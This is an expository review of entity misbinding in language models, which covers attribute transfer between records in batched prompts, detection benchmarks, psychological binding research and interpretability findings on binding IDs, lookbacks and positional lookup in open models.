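# Entity misbinding when language model agents process many similar records together

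## What misbinding is and how it differs from other errors

Entity misbinding is an error in which a language model attaches a detail of one person, document or account to another. It can arise whenever a single prompt holds several entries of the same kind, such as a batch of support tickets or the notes on a ward of patients. Each entry is a record, the details in it are its attributes, and a binding is the link the model holds between an entity and an attribute while reading. A misbinding occurs when the model gives a value for one record that belongs to another record in the same context, which is everything the model reads in one call.

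Suppose an agent, a language model that can use software tools, handles refunds for an online shop and reads five requests at once.

| Request | Customer | Refund due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana Whitfield | $48.00 |
| 2 | Marta Jensen | $312.50 |
| 3 | Luis Ortega | $19.99 |
| 4 | Marta Jansen | $87.25 (she first asked for $95.00, then corrected it) |
| 5 | Priya Nair | $140.00 |

The agent's summary lists $312.50 for Marta Jansen. Both the name and the amount appear in the original requests, but the amount belongs to another customer. A program that looks up each name and each amount separately will find them all and miss the error, because it doesn't check which customer each amount belongs to.

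Published detectors also miss this kind of error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained small classifiers on the internals of open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They say the core limitation of their method is that many factual errors assert a false relation between real entities, so there is no fabricated entity to flag. Metrics that verify facts one at a time can miss such errors too. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that open models such as Llama-chat wrote paragraphs in which each fact could be verified but the facts concerned different entities. FActScore, a metric that splits a text into single facts and verifies each, overestimated how factual those paragraphs were. Chiang and Lee's version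 of the metric, adapted to ambiguous entities, scored four open models more than 10% lower.

Comparing whole statements with the source works better, though not perfectly. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the evidence and had it mark the unsupported passages in model outputs. It found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that human annotators had marked. A second model classified 64% of the 2,524 complete misses as faulty human labels and 7% as misattribution, meaning content assigned to the wrong source or entity. Excluding the faulty labels, misattribution makes up about a fifth of the misses. The classification is approximate and covers only the misses, so it doesn't give an overall rate of misattribution.

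### Six errors that look alike

An accuracy score would mark all of the following outputs for request 4 as simply wrong.

| Error | What the agent does | Misbinding? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute from another record | Lists $312.50 for Marta Jansen | Yes |
| Outdated value of the same record | Lists $95.00 | No |
| List shifted by one row | Lists $140.00, and gives the other customers the next row's amount too | Yes, but counted separately |
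| Action on the wrong record | Pays $87.25 into Marta Jensen's account | Yes, with the account as the value |
| Invented value | Lists $92.10, which appears nowhere | No |
| Omission | Leaves Marta Jansen out | No |

Using an outdated value resembles misbinding because the model replaces the correct value with another one that it read. But $95.00 was Jansen's own figure, so the model matched the amount to the right customer and erred only in using an earlier version.

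Almost every row in a shifted list meets the definition of misbinding, but the cause may be quite different. The model may have held every binding correctly and only lost its place, skipping a row as it wrote. One such slip produces four or five wrong amounts, and an evaluator who counts them as independent misbindings will overstate how often bindings fail.

When an agent acts on the wrong record, it has passed another record's identifier to the tool. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, define this failure as choosing the correct tool but acting on an entity other than the intended one. An agent that cancels Jansen's order when it should have refunded her has instead made a wrong-tool error. Their definition also assumes that a right answer exists. If the instruction were "refund Marta" and there were several Martas, nobody could tell which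 one the user meant, and the safe response would be to ask.

Misbinding is also narrower than cross-record contamination, which occurs whenever other records in a prompt affect the output for one record but shouldn't. For example, an agent might judge Nair's modest claim more harshly because the request above it looked fraudulent. This is contamination but not misbinding, because no value has moved from one record to the other.

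### The formal test

Number the records in the context from 1 to *n*. Let *a*ᵢ be the true value of some attribute for record *i*, and let *â*ₜ be the value that the model outputs for record *t*. The output is a misbinding if

*â*ₜ ≠ *a*ₜ and *â*ₜ = *a*ⱼ for some other record *j* ≠ *t*.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, apply this test to vision-language models. They collected 524 pictures with groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and asked 9,580 questions about colours and positions. Models answered with another object's attribute or position on between 5.8% (Gemini-3.5-Flash) and 34.0% (LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model) of all questions. In six of the seven models, these transfers outnumbered answers that matched nothing in the group. Around 80% of the transfers came from an object next to the right one, but a model that picked a wrong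 object at random would pick a neighbour roughly 60% of the time, because most groups had only three members. These results are for images, and models may well behave differently on text records.

The test depends on distinctive values. If Jensen and Jansen were each due $50, a model could read the wrong record and still print the right amount, and the test would miss the error. When an attribute has few possible values, the test can instead count wrong guesses as misbindings. Suppose an attribute has *v* equally common values and a model that has lost the right one guesses wrong. Among *n* records, the guess will match at least one other record with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*v*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a ticket status with five options and 20 records, that is almost 99%, so the test would label nearly every wrong guess a misbinding. For an amount with 10,000 possible values, it is about 0.2%. Giving each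 record values that no other record shares therefore makes errors easier to trace in practice.

### Why the cause matters

Checking amounts against the source catches invented ones, and counting rows catches omissions, but neither catches the $312.50 wrongly listed for Jansen. If she receives Jensen's amount because the two records interfere with each other, separating them should help. If the agent lost its place in the list, making it repeat the request number on every line may be enough.

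*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) expresses part of this difference in probabilities. The "key" is the cue a model uses to select its answer. In a knowledge-deficit error, the model cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one even under the correct key. In a context-distraction error, the answer under the correct key is nearly certain, but the context makes a competing key more probable. Misbinding in a batch resembles context distraction if the model answers correctly when it is given Jansen's request alone. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no family of detectors was best on every benchmark, as one would expect if wrong answers have several sources.

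Some evidence from images also suggests that binding errors and invention are separate failures. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) compared how well three open models answered questions about relations, colours and counts with how often a model reported absent objects. Across 200 pictures, the correlation was about −0.05. The measure was noisy because there were few questions per picture, so the result rules out a moderate link but not a weak one.

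Even when an error is correctly identified as misbinding, removing the neighbouring objects may not fix it. When Xu and colleagues cropped each picture to the object in question, LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate fell from 34% to 15%, which is consistent with neighbouring objects having competed, but Gemini-3.5-Flash's rate rose from 7% to 9%. Cropping also changed the wording of the question and removed useful surroundings, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing neighbouring objects.

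### The binding problem in psychology

Psychologists found the same kind of error in human vision. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people register features such as colour and shape early, automatically and in parallel, but need focused attention to join them into objects. In one experiment, six people searched for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, and each additional item added about 60 milliseconds to the search. When a single feature distinguished the target (a blue letter, or an S), each additional item added about 3 milliseconds. The theory predicts that without attention, features are not tied to objects and may recombine into "illusory conjunctions". In an example from *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects*, a person who glimpses a red X and a yellow Y may report a yellow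 X and a red Y. Treisman and Schmidt tested this in 1982, and *Illusory conjunctions* recounts that people under load joined features of different items (misbinding) more often than they reported features that nobody had shown them (invention). The same paper objects that the loaded condition also differed in exposure time and in how soon people reported, which weakens the case that attention was the cause.

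Misbinding is possible because the codes for features are reusable. A system with one unit for each of ten colours and one for each of ten shapes can describe a hundred kinds of object with twenty units. But when it is given a red square and a blue circle together, the active units are red, square, blue and circle, exactly as they would be for a blue square and a red circle. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) discusses this problem, known as the superposition catastrophe, and traces a simple form of it in neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. Any system that reuses its codes needs another signal to record which features go together.

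Later work on human memory bears on the two Martas. Researchers show people several items, ask for a feature of one, and count a "swap error" when the answer belongs to another. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, estimated that swaps account for more than a third of responses when people hold eight items. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, argue that people swap because they remember the cue imprecisely and select a similar item, not because they have lost the link between an item and its feature. In the refund example, the model might likewise bind both amounts correctly and then confuse "Jansen" with "Jensen" when it looks one up. The output would be the same as if it had bound the amounts wrongly. Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022) argue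 more generally that any measure of swaps depends on a theory of memory, in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments*. The formal test has the same limit, because it identifies where a value came from but not which step failed.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can look inside a language model directly. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. The vector passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer adds its result to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vectors that a model computes during a run are its activations, as opposed to its weights, which training has fixed. The weights don't contain what the shop owes Marta Jansen, so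 the binding between her and $87.25 has to exist in the activations.

Information moves between tokens through attention, a mechanism that has little beyond its name in common with Treisman's. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term and the key like a label; the value is the content that a successful search brings back. Token *i* gives an earlier token *j* the weight

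*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all tokens up to *i*. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to their weights. So the lookup returns a blend, and how pure the blend is depends on how well the keys differ. Suppose that a query for Jansen scores 6 against Jansen's key and 5 against Jensen's, and that all other scores are negligible. Jansen's value then gets 73% of the weight and Jensen's 27%. With scores of 6 and 1, Jansen's share would be above 99%. Real models run many such lookups in every layer, so one blurred lookup need not produce a wrong answer.

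The models also read from left to right, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "pie" can take in information about Ann, but the vector at "Ann" cannot take in anything about pie. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that earlier studies found that models gather the information about a group of entities at the last of them, where attention can find it later. In the refund list, then, the vectors at "$87.25" can carry a mark, which researchers call a binding ID, that ties the amount to the name before it. When the model processes request 2, it has not yet read request 4, so the vectors for Jensen cannot reflect that a Jansen will follow.

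### Interchange interventions

Researchers test what a particular vector contributes by running a model on two inputs and copying activations from one run into the other, a method much of the literature calls activation patching. For example, the original input might be "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and the counterfactual input the same text with the question "Who loves jam?" The experimenter records the vector at the last token of the counterfactual run at some layer, substitutes it at the same position and layer in the original run, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from Ann to Pete, the copied vector carried information that decides which person the model names. Repeating this at each layer shows where that information appears. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the operation generally as fixing some variables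 of a system to the values they would have had under a different input.

A changed answer does not show what information the vector contained. In this example, it might have been the word "jam", the fact that the answer lies in the first clause, or the name Pete. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters design pairs of inputs for which each would produce a different answer, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. They can also replace only the subspace of the vector in which they suspect a feature lies, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes. Support for a proposed algorithm is a matter of degree, and one measure, given in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), is the proportion of interventions that have the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. All of these methods require access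 to a model's activations, which companies that offer their models only as an online service do not usually give to outsiders.

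## How models mark which attribute belongs to which entity

Whether it reads a refund list or a two-sentence story, a language model must track which attribute belongs to which entity. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model must link Bob to Thailand to answer which city he lives in. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives an entity and its attribute the same internal mark, called a binding ID. They tested this mostly on LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters.

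On this account, the vector that the model computes at "Alice" encodes the name and a mark that means roughly "pair 1". The vector at "France" encodes the country and the same mark, while Bob and Thailand get mark 2. The marks don't depend on the words, so any other name and country in the first sentence would also get mark 1. To answer the question, the model uses Bob's mark to find the attribute in the context with the same mark, Thailand, and retrieves its capital, Bangkok, from the weights.

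Feng and Steinhardt also proposed that content and mark simply add up. For an entity *e* and an attribute *a* in pair number *k*,

entity activation = *f*ₑ(*e*) + *b*ₑ(*k*)

attribute activation = *f*ₐ(*a*) + *b*ₐ(*k*).

The *f* vectors encode the content, and the *b* vectors mark which attribute belongs to which entity. The two marks of a pair, *b*ₑ(*k*) and *b*ₐ(*k*), can differ as long as the model can match them.

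### Testing the marks

If the account is right, the vector at "France" holds everything the model will later use about the first attribute, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. To test this, they ran the model on a second story with other people and countries, then copied the vector of its first country into the original run and held the rest of the story's vectors fixed. The model then favoured the new country's capital when asked about Alice, and still favoured Bangkok when asked about Bob. After they also copied the vector of the first person's name, the model answered correctly for the new person and had no clear preference when asked about Alice.

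The model does not seem to match names to countries by their positions in the text. LLaMA models apply position information afresh at every layer, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped places, and the answers barely changed. Moving the countries made the later one slightly more probable, whichever person the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards later items and correct for it in their accuracy scores.

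Their most direct test edits the marks alone. Over 500 samples, they averaged the difference between the vectors at the second and the first country. The countries varied from sample to sample, so their content cancelled out and left Δₐ = *b*ₐ(2) − *b*ₐ(1). Adding Δₐ to the vector at "France" gives

*f*ₐ(France) + *b*ₐ(1) + Δₐ = *f*ₐ(France) + *b*ₐ(2),

and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" gives that country mark 1. The text still places Alice in France, but the model should now answer as if she lived in Thailand. The table shows how often it kept to the original text when choosing between the two countries.

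| Marks exchanged | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of marks restored the original answers because each name again matched its own country. Edits using random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or more, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

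Editing the bindings also affects further reasoning. In one variant, the context said only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question added facts such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b got 73% to 79% of these questions right. Exchanging one set of marks reduced its accuracy to between 24% and 28%. The method worked almost perfectly on statements that join three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", which are slightly closer to a record with several fields.

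Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether marks from one task work in another. In stories about three people and three countries, they replaced the marks with ones they had measured elsewhere. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Source of the replacement marks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| Sentences that list all names before all countries | 87% |
| People and the food they like | 80% |
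| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| People and one-sentence biographies | 47% |
| Random directions | 31% |

The model seems to use the same set of marks for many kinds of content. The result for biographies is probably weak because the method edits the vector of a single token, while the information in a biography is spread over many tokens. Customer records and patient notes are more like the biographies than like one-word country names.

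Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two open families, Pythia and LLaMA. Swapping the marks produced the expected swap in answers more reliably in larger models.

### When two marks lie close together

In a further experiment on LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two marks in a two-pair story, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a vector of their choice to each pair. Vectors that were far apart restored high accuracy, even when they were unlike any mark the model had produced itself. When the two vectors were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the model gave Alice's answer for Bob about as often as Bob's own.

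Such an error is a misbinding, and a later model of the comparison makes the reason plain. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, describe the match between entity *k* and attribute *j* by a score *b*ₑ(*k*)ᵀ*H* *b*ₐ(*j*), where *H* is a fixed matrix and the score is high only if *k* = *j*. When the model looks up request 4 in the refund list, the right amount therefore beats the amount in request 2 by

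*b*ₑ(4)ᵀ*H* [*b*ₐ(4) − *b*ₐ(2)].

The difference in brackets shrinks to zero as the two marks approach each other. If attention used these scores directly, the lookup would blend the two amounts more evenly as the difference shrank. Feng and Steinhardt only speculated that attention makes this comparison. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) has since found order information of this kind in attention's queries and keys.

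Crowded marks are therefore a possible cause of misbinding in real records. But Feng and Steinhardt put the marks close together themselves, and in the unedited stories the model almost never confused the two people. The experiment doesn't show whether marks become crowded without such editing, for example in a batch of twenty tickets with long names and several amounts each.

Crowding also would not explain why Marta Jansen in particular would receive Marta Jensen's refund. In the additive account, a mark depends on the pair's number, not the name. Similar spelling therefore brings *f*ₑ(Jansen) close to *f*ₑ(Jensen) but does not change *b*ₑ(4) or *b*ₑ(2). A model that confused the names would retrieve the wrong mark at the start of the lookup. Crowding would instead cause errors between requests whose marks are close together, regardless of the customers' names.

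Some evidence suggests that marks crowd together even without an experimenter's intervention. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models address stated facts by their order of mention, and that these addresses lie in a low-rank subspace (one with few independent directions) where later facts crowd together. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. In a text about three people, their measure of binding barely separated the second person from the third. This may be a fault of the measure, because swapping those two people's marks still swapped the countries the model assigned to them, so the model could tell them apart.

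### Order of mention

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) describe the mark, or "abstract ID", as largely a record of whether an item came first, second or third. They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and collected the vector at the box's name in the query "Box Z contains the". Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, revealed a direction in the middle layers along which the boxes lined up in the order they were listed. Dai and colleagues call an item's place in this order its ordering ID.

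They then moved the vector for Box Z, the first box, along this direction in equal steps. After one step the model output "stone", from the second box. After two steps it output "map", from the third. It output "map" again after three steps and "string", from the fifth box, after four, so it never output the coat in the fourth. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range on the line, and a step may fall short of the next range or jump over it. Across 1,000 lists for each of six sentence patterns, the favoured answer roughly followed the number of steps. They found similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

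If a model marks refund requests in this way, neighbouring requests have neighbouring marks, and a small displacement could make the model assign a customer the amount from the next request. When Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of various lengths before the list, a box's place on the line still followed its order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler, so the place doesn't simply reflect the number of preceding tokens.

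Their last experiment qualifies the binding ID account. They rewrote the lists so that nothing connected a box to an object, with text like "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order signals of boxes and objects remained strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. So the direction mainly encodes order, even when there is no binding to encode. In a list with one attribute per entity, the first name always goes with the first attribute, so a mark for "first" links them just as well as a mark for "pair 1". Feng and Steinhardt's position test cannot distinguish these two kinds of mark, because it moved the vectors only after the model had computed them, when any order signal would already have been in place.

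Order is probably not the only thing that determines which mark an attribute gets. Feng and colleagues examined texts that introduce Greg and Laura, then say what "the former" and "the latter" like to eat. "The former" carried Greg's mark and "the latter" carried Laura's, whichever phrase came first, though they base this on plotted examples and give no count. In a more systematic test, their measure of binding was partly sensitive to order, and the model's answers became fragile when the text presented names and attributes in an unusual order. Such a model would handle a batch well if every ticket gave the customer and then the amount, but it may do worse if tickets mix the order or refer back to one another.

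### Lookbacks

Dai and colleagues examined only the vectors in the question, so they did not show how the order signal gets from the list to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025) traced this path in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and ran further tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They gave the models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked what a character believes a container holds.

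Prakash and colleagues call the pattern they found a lookback. It starts with a piece of identifying information, the source reference, such as "second character". The model copies this to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that holds the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model needs that payload. Attention at the later token uses the pointer as its query, matches it to the address, and brings the payload forward. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn this because the story comes before the question, and labeling information for later retrieval saves the model from working out every possible answer in advance.

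The model answers using two lookbacks in a row. Suppose it is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. By about layer 38, the vector at "coffee" holds the order numbers of Carla and the cup as its address, and the order number of coffee, "second drink", as its payload. The first lookback matches Carla and the cup in the question to that address and brings back only "second drink". The second lookback uses this number as its pointer and fetches the word "coffee" between layers 52 and 56.

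One interchange intervention supports this sequence particularly well. Prakash and colleagues prepared a second story that introduced Carla before Bob and used different drinks, so the correct answer, "tea", was now the first drink. They copied the vector at the final token of the question from this run into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, although "beer" was not the correct answer in either run. At those layers, the vector must have contained something like "first drink" rather than a particular word.

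In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the model matches a name to an attribute by one shared mark. Lookbacks add a second step, so there are two points where a value could come from the wrong record. A refund agent might fetch the wrong order number for Jansen, or fetch the right number and then match it to the wrong amount. Prakash and colleagues ran their experiments on 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so they describe how lookups succeed and give no rates for either failure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also look items up by name or by a direct pointer to the answer, as well as by order.

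### Exceptions to shared marks

Some tasks don't fit the scheme. Feng and Steinhardt studied multiple-choice questions that list the options first, such as "C: Negative" on one line and "A: Positive" on the next. LLaMA-30b could not handle this format, so they used tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model. They wrote a second prompt that swapped the option labels but kept the words in the same order. They then copied its vectors for the end of each option ("ative" or "itive" and the whitespace after it) into the first prompt.

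The model's answers followed the exchanged letters almost completely. Under the binding ID account, they should not have changed, since each option kept its wording and its place in the list. The vectors at the end of each option must therefore have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, in which the model stores one item's content with the other and needs no mark to link them. They did not establish when a model uses each method, so it's unclear which would apply to a list of numbered tickets with one-word statuses. With direct binding, crowded marks could not cause an error, although similar labels still might.

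A single token may also need two bindings, as when Alice prepares food and Bob eats it. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that open models struggle with this but frontier models can do it. It is unclear how frontier models do this. They may combine role and person into one signal, keep several slots on the token, or put one of the bindings on a neighbouring token. Such cases are common in business records, where one amount can be both what Jensen paid and what Jansen should receive. A model that could attach the amount to only one of them might misreport the other.

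### Reading bindings out of the activations

If a model outputs a wrong amount, its activations might reveal whether it held the wrong binding or failed later. To read activations, Feng and colleagues built propositional probes, which use small classifiers that take activations as input. One set of probes detects names, countries, foods and occupations at individual tokens. The method then pairs each attribute with the name whose mark matches it best, and outputs statements such as "Carol lives in Italy".

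The pairing requires an estimate of the matrix *H*. To get one, Feng and colleagues took stories about two people and moved both marks to their midpoint, which reduced the model's answers to chance. They then pushed the name vectors apart in some direction *x* and the country vectors apart in some direction *y*, and measured the average probability *F*(*x*, *y*) of a correct answer. This probability starts at 0.5 and rises only if *x* and *y* match as the two marks of a pair do, so the second derivative of *F* with respect to *x* and *y* gives an estimate of *H*. They found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in the model's vectors were enough to exchange one person's bindings for another's.

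Each test text contained six facts about two people. Feng and colleagues compared the probes' results with the model's answers about each fact, first normally and then after the instruction "Always answer the opposite". The percentages are the share of texts for which each method got all six facts right.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes | Asking, with the instruction | Probes, with the instruction |
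|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple template | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Short story | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Story in Spanish | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

The instruction made the answers much less accurate but left the bindings almost unchanged, so a wrong output doesn't imply a wrong binding. The probes' scores for stories understate their accuracy, because a story counts as a failure if even one of its six statements is wrong. For English stories, the probes' statements had a 90% overlap with the true ones, measured as shared statements divided by all statements in either set. Part of the drop in Spanish came from the food classifier rather than from binding. The method got no text entirely right when a random 50-dimensional subspace replaced the estimated one.

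The bindings themselves can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues gave a model texts that stated each person's gender and occupation, and its answers leaned towards stereotypes. The probes showed the same tendency, but more weakly. The researchers conclude that bias affects both how the model binds and how it later answers. A refund agent could make a similar error if one amount seemed more typical of a certain kind of customer, but the study tested only gender.

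The probes are still far from usable for checking batches. They cover a small closed vocabulary, and Feng and colleagues warn that they may be too noisy for texts with more than two entities. Records that change pose another problem. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B as it processed text about boxes whose contents changed, and found no consistent record of the overall state in the vector at the final token. Probing that vector might therefore not reliably recover Jansen's current refund after her correction from $95.00 to $87.25.

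### How binding develops in training

Models learn these mechanisms during training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how one developed in a transformer with 37.8 million parameters. They trained it on 17-line programs with lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", and the model had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. To find that value, it has to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore assignments outside the chain.

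For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%. In this phase it used a shortcut, giving the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains in the generated programs tended to start there. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose above 99%, and interventions showed that the model was now passing the value along the chain from line to line.

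The finished model still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line, sending that number straight to the end of the program in an early layer. It used the systematic route only when the shortcut would have failed. Large language models may retain similar shortcuts from early training. If so, they could take wrong values from the first record in a batch for reasons unrelated to that record's mark, although Wu and colleagues did not test this.

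*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines what makes a network learn binding IDs. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". At the final word, they swapped the binding IDs for the first and second pairs and counted how often the answer switched to the other person's attribute. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, any of which could be an entity or an attribute, the answer switched every time. It switched 44% of the time when each word always played the same role in training, and 23% of the time when the vocabulary had only five words. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, more than the transformer design, leads networks to develop binding IDs.

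High accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network has them. In a related task, Li and Webb had networks continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a 12-layer network reached 95% accuracy using a statistical shortcut. It developed the abstract mechanism only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller two-layer network learned more slowly but developed the mechanism as soon as it became accurate.

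These were small networks on artificial tasks, and Li and Webb say it's unclear how the process unfolds in large models with mixed data. There is less evidence from pretrained language models. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* reports that the addresses for stated facts form early in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Feng and Steinhardt found that binding IDs become more reliable as models get larger. Together, these findings suggest that large current models have such marks. If so, when these models mix up records, the marks are more likely to be crowded or misread than missing.

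## How models look up a bound attribute, and why the middle of a list blurs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lookup by order positional, lookup by name lexical, and lookup by direct pointer reflexive. Suppose the question asks for Marta Jansen's refund, which is in the fourth request. The positional mechanism goes to the fourth request in the list, the lexical mechanism goes to the request that contains her name, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer straight to the amount.

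When a model works normally, all three lead to the same record, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. To separate them, the researchers used an interchange intervention on pairs of short texts like these.

| Place | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
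| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different new answer.

| New answer | What the vector carried | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | "Second place", where Ann stood in the counterfactual | Positional |
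| Ale | The name Ann, who loves ale in the original | Lexical |
| Pie | A pointer to "pie", the counterfactual answer | Reflexive |
| Tea | Nothing that changed the outcome | None |

### Why the model needs a direct pointer

The lexical mechanism works in only one direction, because the token that holds the answer must carry the queried word as a label. For "What does Tim love?", the vector at "tea" can carry the label "Tim", because the model has already processed the name. For "Who loves tea?", the vector at "Tim" would need the label "tea", which the model has not yet processed at that point.

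The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem. The model creates a pointer at "Tim" that refers to that same token, and copies it into the vector at "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model finds the earlier "tea", retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came before the queried word in its clause, they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy from about 98% to 6%. When the answer came after the queried word, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they stopped the queried word from attending to any item in the list at any layer, so the name alone was almost enough to find the answer.

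The model may instead have answered "pie" in the four-person example because the vector already contained the answer, not a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the counterfactual so that its answer was "cod", a word that isn't in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

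In the refund list, the amount follows the name, so the model can use the lexical mechanism to answer how much Jansen should receive, but it needs the pointer to answer which customer should receive $87.25. It could fail on either question independently of the other, even though both concern the same binding.

### The blur in the middle

The experiments covered nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each of the ten tasks had its own sentence template, such as objects in boxes or musicians and their instruments. All nine models did two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten. The lists had 3 to 20 groups, each made up of two or three items that belong together, like a short record.

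In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the others. Answers that matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions came mostly from groups near the position the vector indicated, and they became rarer with distance from it. The positional signal therefore seems to be exact for the first group but only approximate for a middle group, something like "around tenth".

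The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of a 20-group list, the results changed little. They also trained a classifier to predict a group's position in the list from the model's vectors. It separated the first and last groups easily but confused those in the middle, more so as the list got longer.

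The distances between the model's internal addresses may explain the blur. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Yufa Zhou used lists of facts about what people eat to measure the average change in the final vector when a question switches from the first fact to the second. Zhou then added the average change to a question about the first fact of an unrelated list. With similar changes for every pair of places in a four-fact list, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. In lists of up to eight facts, the method reached the first fact most reliably and became less reliable towards the middle. The distance between a fact's address and its nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in success within each model.

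Some evidence suggests that errors don't come mainly from neighbouring entries. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found that an entry's position in the list helped predict whether a lookup failed, but that the wrong value came from an adjacent entry no more often than chance. Its prompts put a block of unrelated text between the list and the question, so the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable.

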